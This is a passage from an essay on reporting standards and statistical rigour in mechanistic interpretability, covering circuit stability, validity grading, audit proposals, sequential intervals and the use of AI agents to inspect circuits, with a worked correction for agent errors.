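Several recent proposals set out what a paper should disclose. In one, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times, searching for a circuit each time, and reporting how much the circuits overlap and how often they disagree with the model. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share about 89 to reach that threshold. In their own resampling tests, the index averaged 0.56 across all models and tasks.

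A stable circuit can still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues compared seven ways of running the search on subject–verb agreement in a version of Llama-3.2-1B. Three of the other six circuits met the 0.8 mark for overlap with the most central one, yet each of the seven disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of inputs. An unstable circuit isn't necessarily useless either, since different circuits can do the same job. Overlap is therefore worth reporting only alongside a measure of how well the circuits work.

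*Case Studies*, on the Mechanistic Validity website, grades published claims on five kinds of validity: whether the concept makes sense, whether the causal evidence is sound, whether the result generalises, whether the measurements are reliable, and whether the interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Each claim gets an overall verdict, from "proposed" through "causally suggestive" and "triangulated" to "validated". The IOI circuit is only "causally suggestive", because its headline score depends on how researchers disable the other heads and because nobody has tested whether the circuit is specific to this task. These grades involve more judgement than an overlap score, but they show what kind of evidence is missing.

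Lan and colleagues propose an audit system instead of a fixed set of grades. Researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms on a public platform at any time, and would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform would catch problems that appear only years later, as with the IOI algorithm, but it relies on researchers being willing to check each other's work. Their provisional rule against cherry-picking is to test random or complete portions of the data and report the cases that failed.

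Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims. They ask authors to state the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in the ten papers they first examined or in a second audit of 30.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses a problem with ordinary 95 percent intervals, which assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, researchers watch the results come in and stop or change course. Someone who tests for an effect at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm instead of 5 percent. The paper's intervals remain valid however often the researcher looks, even if the researcher chooses new inputs in response to earlier results. They cover the mean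 of a score, so a researcher who wants to estimate prevalence would need to score each input 1 if the mechanism operated and 0 if it didn't.

Orgad and colleagues would instead judge the work by its usefulness. Under their checklist, a finding should lead to a concrete action that beats ordinary methods such as prompting. A steering vector could pass this test even if the explanation for it is wrong, so the checklist can't replace evidence about the mechanism.

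### Cost, premature standards and convenient subgroups

The obvious objection to this procedure is the computation and researchers' time it takes. The first count in the invented study needs only three model runs for each of 100 sentences, or 300 runs in total. Exact patching of every connection needs two runs per connection for each sentence, which would be about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and the same number of sentences. Resampling adds little computation if a researcher saves each sentence's scores, because they can be averaged again without rerunning the model. Researchers' time is often a tighter limit than computation. Cammarata and colleagues expected their study of curve detectors to take a week, but it took months.

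The field could also settle on standards too early. If journals had required statistics on individual neurons in 2020, researchers might have carefully measured the curve detectors using what now looks like the wrong unit of analysis. Lan and colleagues share this concern, so they want "Guides, not Doctrines" and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The risk seems greatest for numerical thresholds such as 0.8. There is little risk in asking researchers how many prompts they tried and how they chose the ones they show, because the answers stay useful whatever the right units turn out to be.

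Splitting prompts into groups also gives researchers more chances to mistake chance patterns for real ones. If someone tries 20 meaningless splits, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level is 64 percent. Small groups make this worse because a mechanism that operates in four out of five sampled sentences could operate in anywhere from 38 to 96 percent of all such sentences. But a ban on unplanned splits would have prevented the discovery about "and", so it is better to report the number of splits tried and test the interesting ones on fresh prompts.

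### Inspection by AI agents

AI systems are greatly reducing the work needed to inspect cases. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe 13,406 signals between components of GPT-2 small, and tested whether each description fitted the signal's own contexts better than random ones. They report that 63 percent passed, with an interval from 62 to 64 percent. They set the test so that about 5 percent of the passes, or roughly 420 descriptions, could be false positives. The interval is probably too narrow for a claim about new prompts, because all the signals came from only 100 prompts.

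Agents can also design experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. It made 6,382 tool calls, including experiments, or about 14 per component analysis. In one test on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it replaced giving with talking in the prompts to see whether an attention head responded only to gifts.

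The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but this was weaker evidence of skill than it seemed, because Claude could list the IOI circuit's heads and their functions from memory when the researchers asked. To test whether it was using the experiments at all, they mixed the real results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Newer models may be better at designing experiments, but they may also have memorised more of the literature.

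Matching the published answer can also be the wrong goal. The agent's experiments did not consistently support the published description of one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

They therefore suggest a check that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The agent's groupings of heads did better than random groupings on this test, but usually worse than the human experts' groupings, and the results varied considerably from run to run. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) instead describes a system for checking the research process, in which AI agents run a study's code to see whether the results support the written claims. The researchers applied it to 30 pieces of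 work by people and AI agents, but someone still has to check the checking agents' work.

A researcher can correct for an agent's mistakes by checking a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose an agent reads circuits for all 2,000 sentences in the invented study and reports some mechanism in 600 of them. The researcher checks 100 of those 600 and finds that 80 are right, then checks 100 of the other 1,400 and finds that the agent missed the mechanism in 5. The corrected prevalence is:

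(600 × 0.80 + 1,400 × 0.05) / 2,000 = 27.5 percent

The 95 percent interval runs from about 24 to 31 percent. Reading 200 random sentences by hand, without the agent, would have given about 21 to 34 percent. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 hand checks, so having the agent read another 10,000 sentences would hardly narrow the interval.
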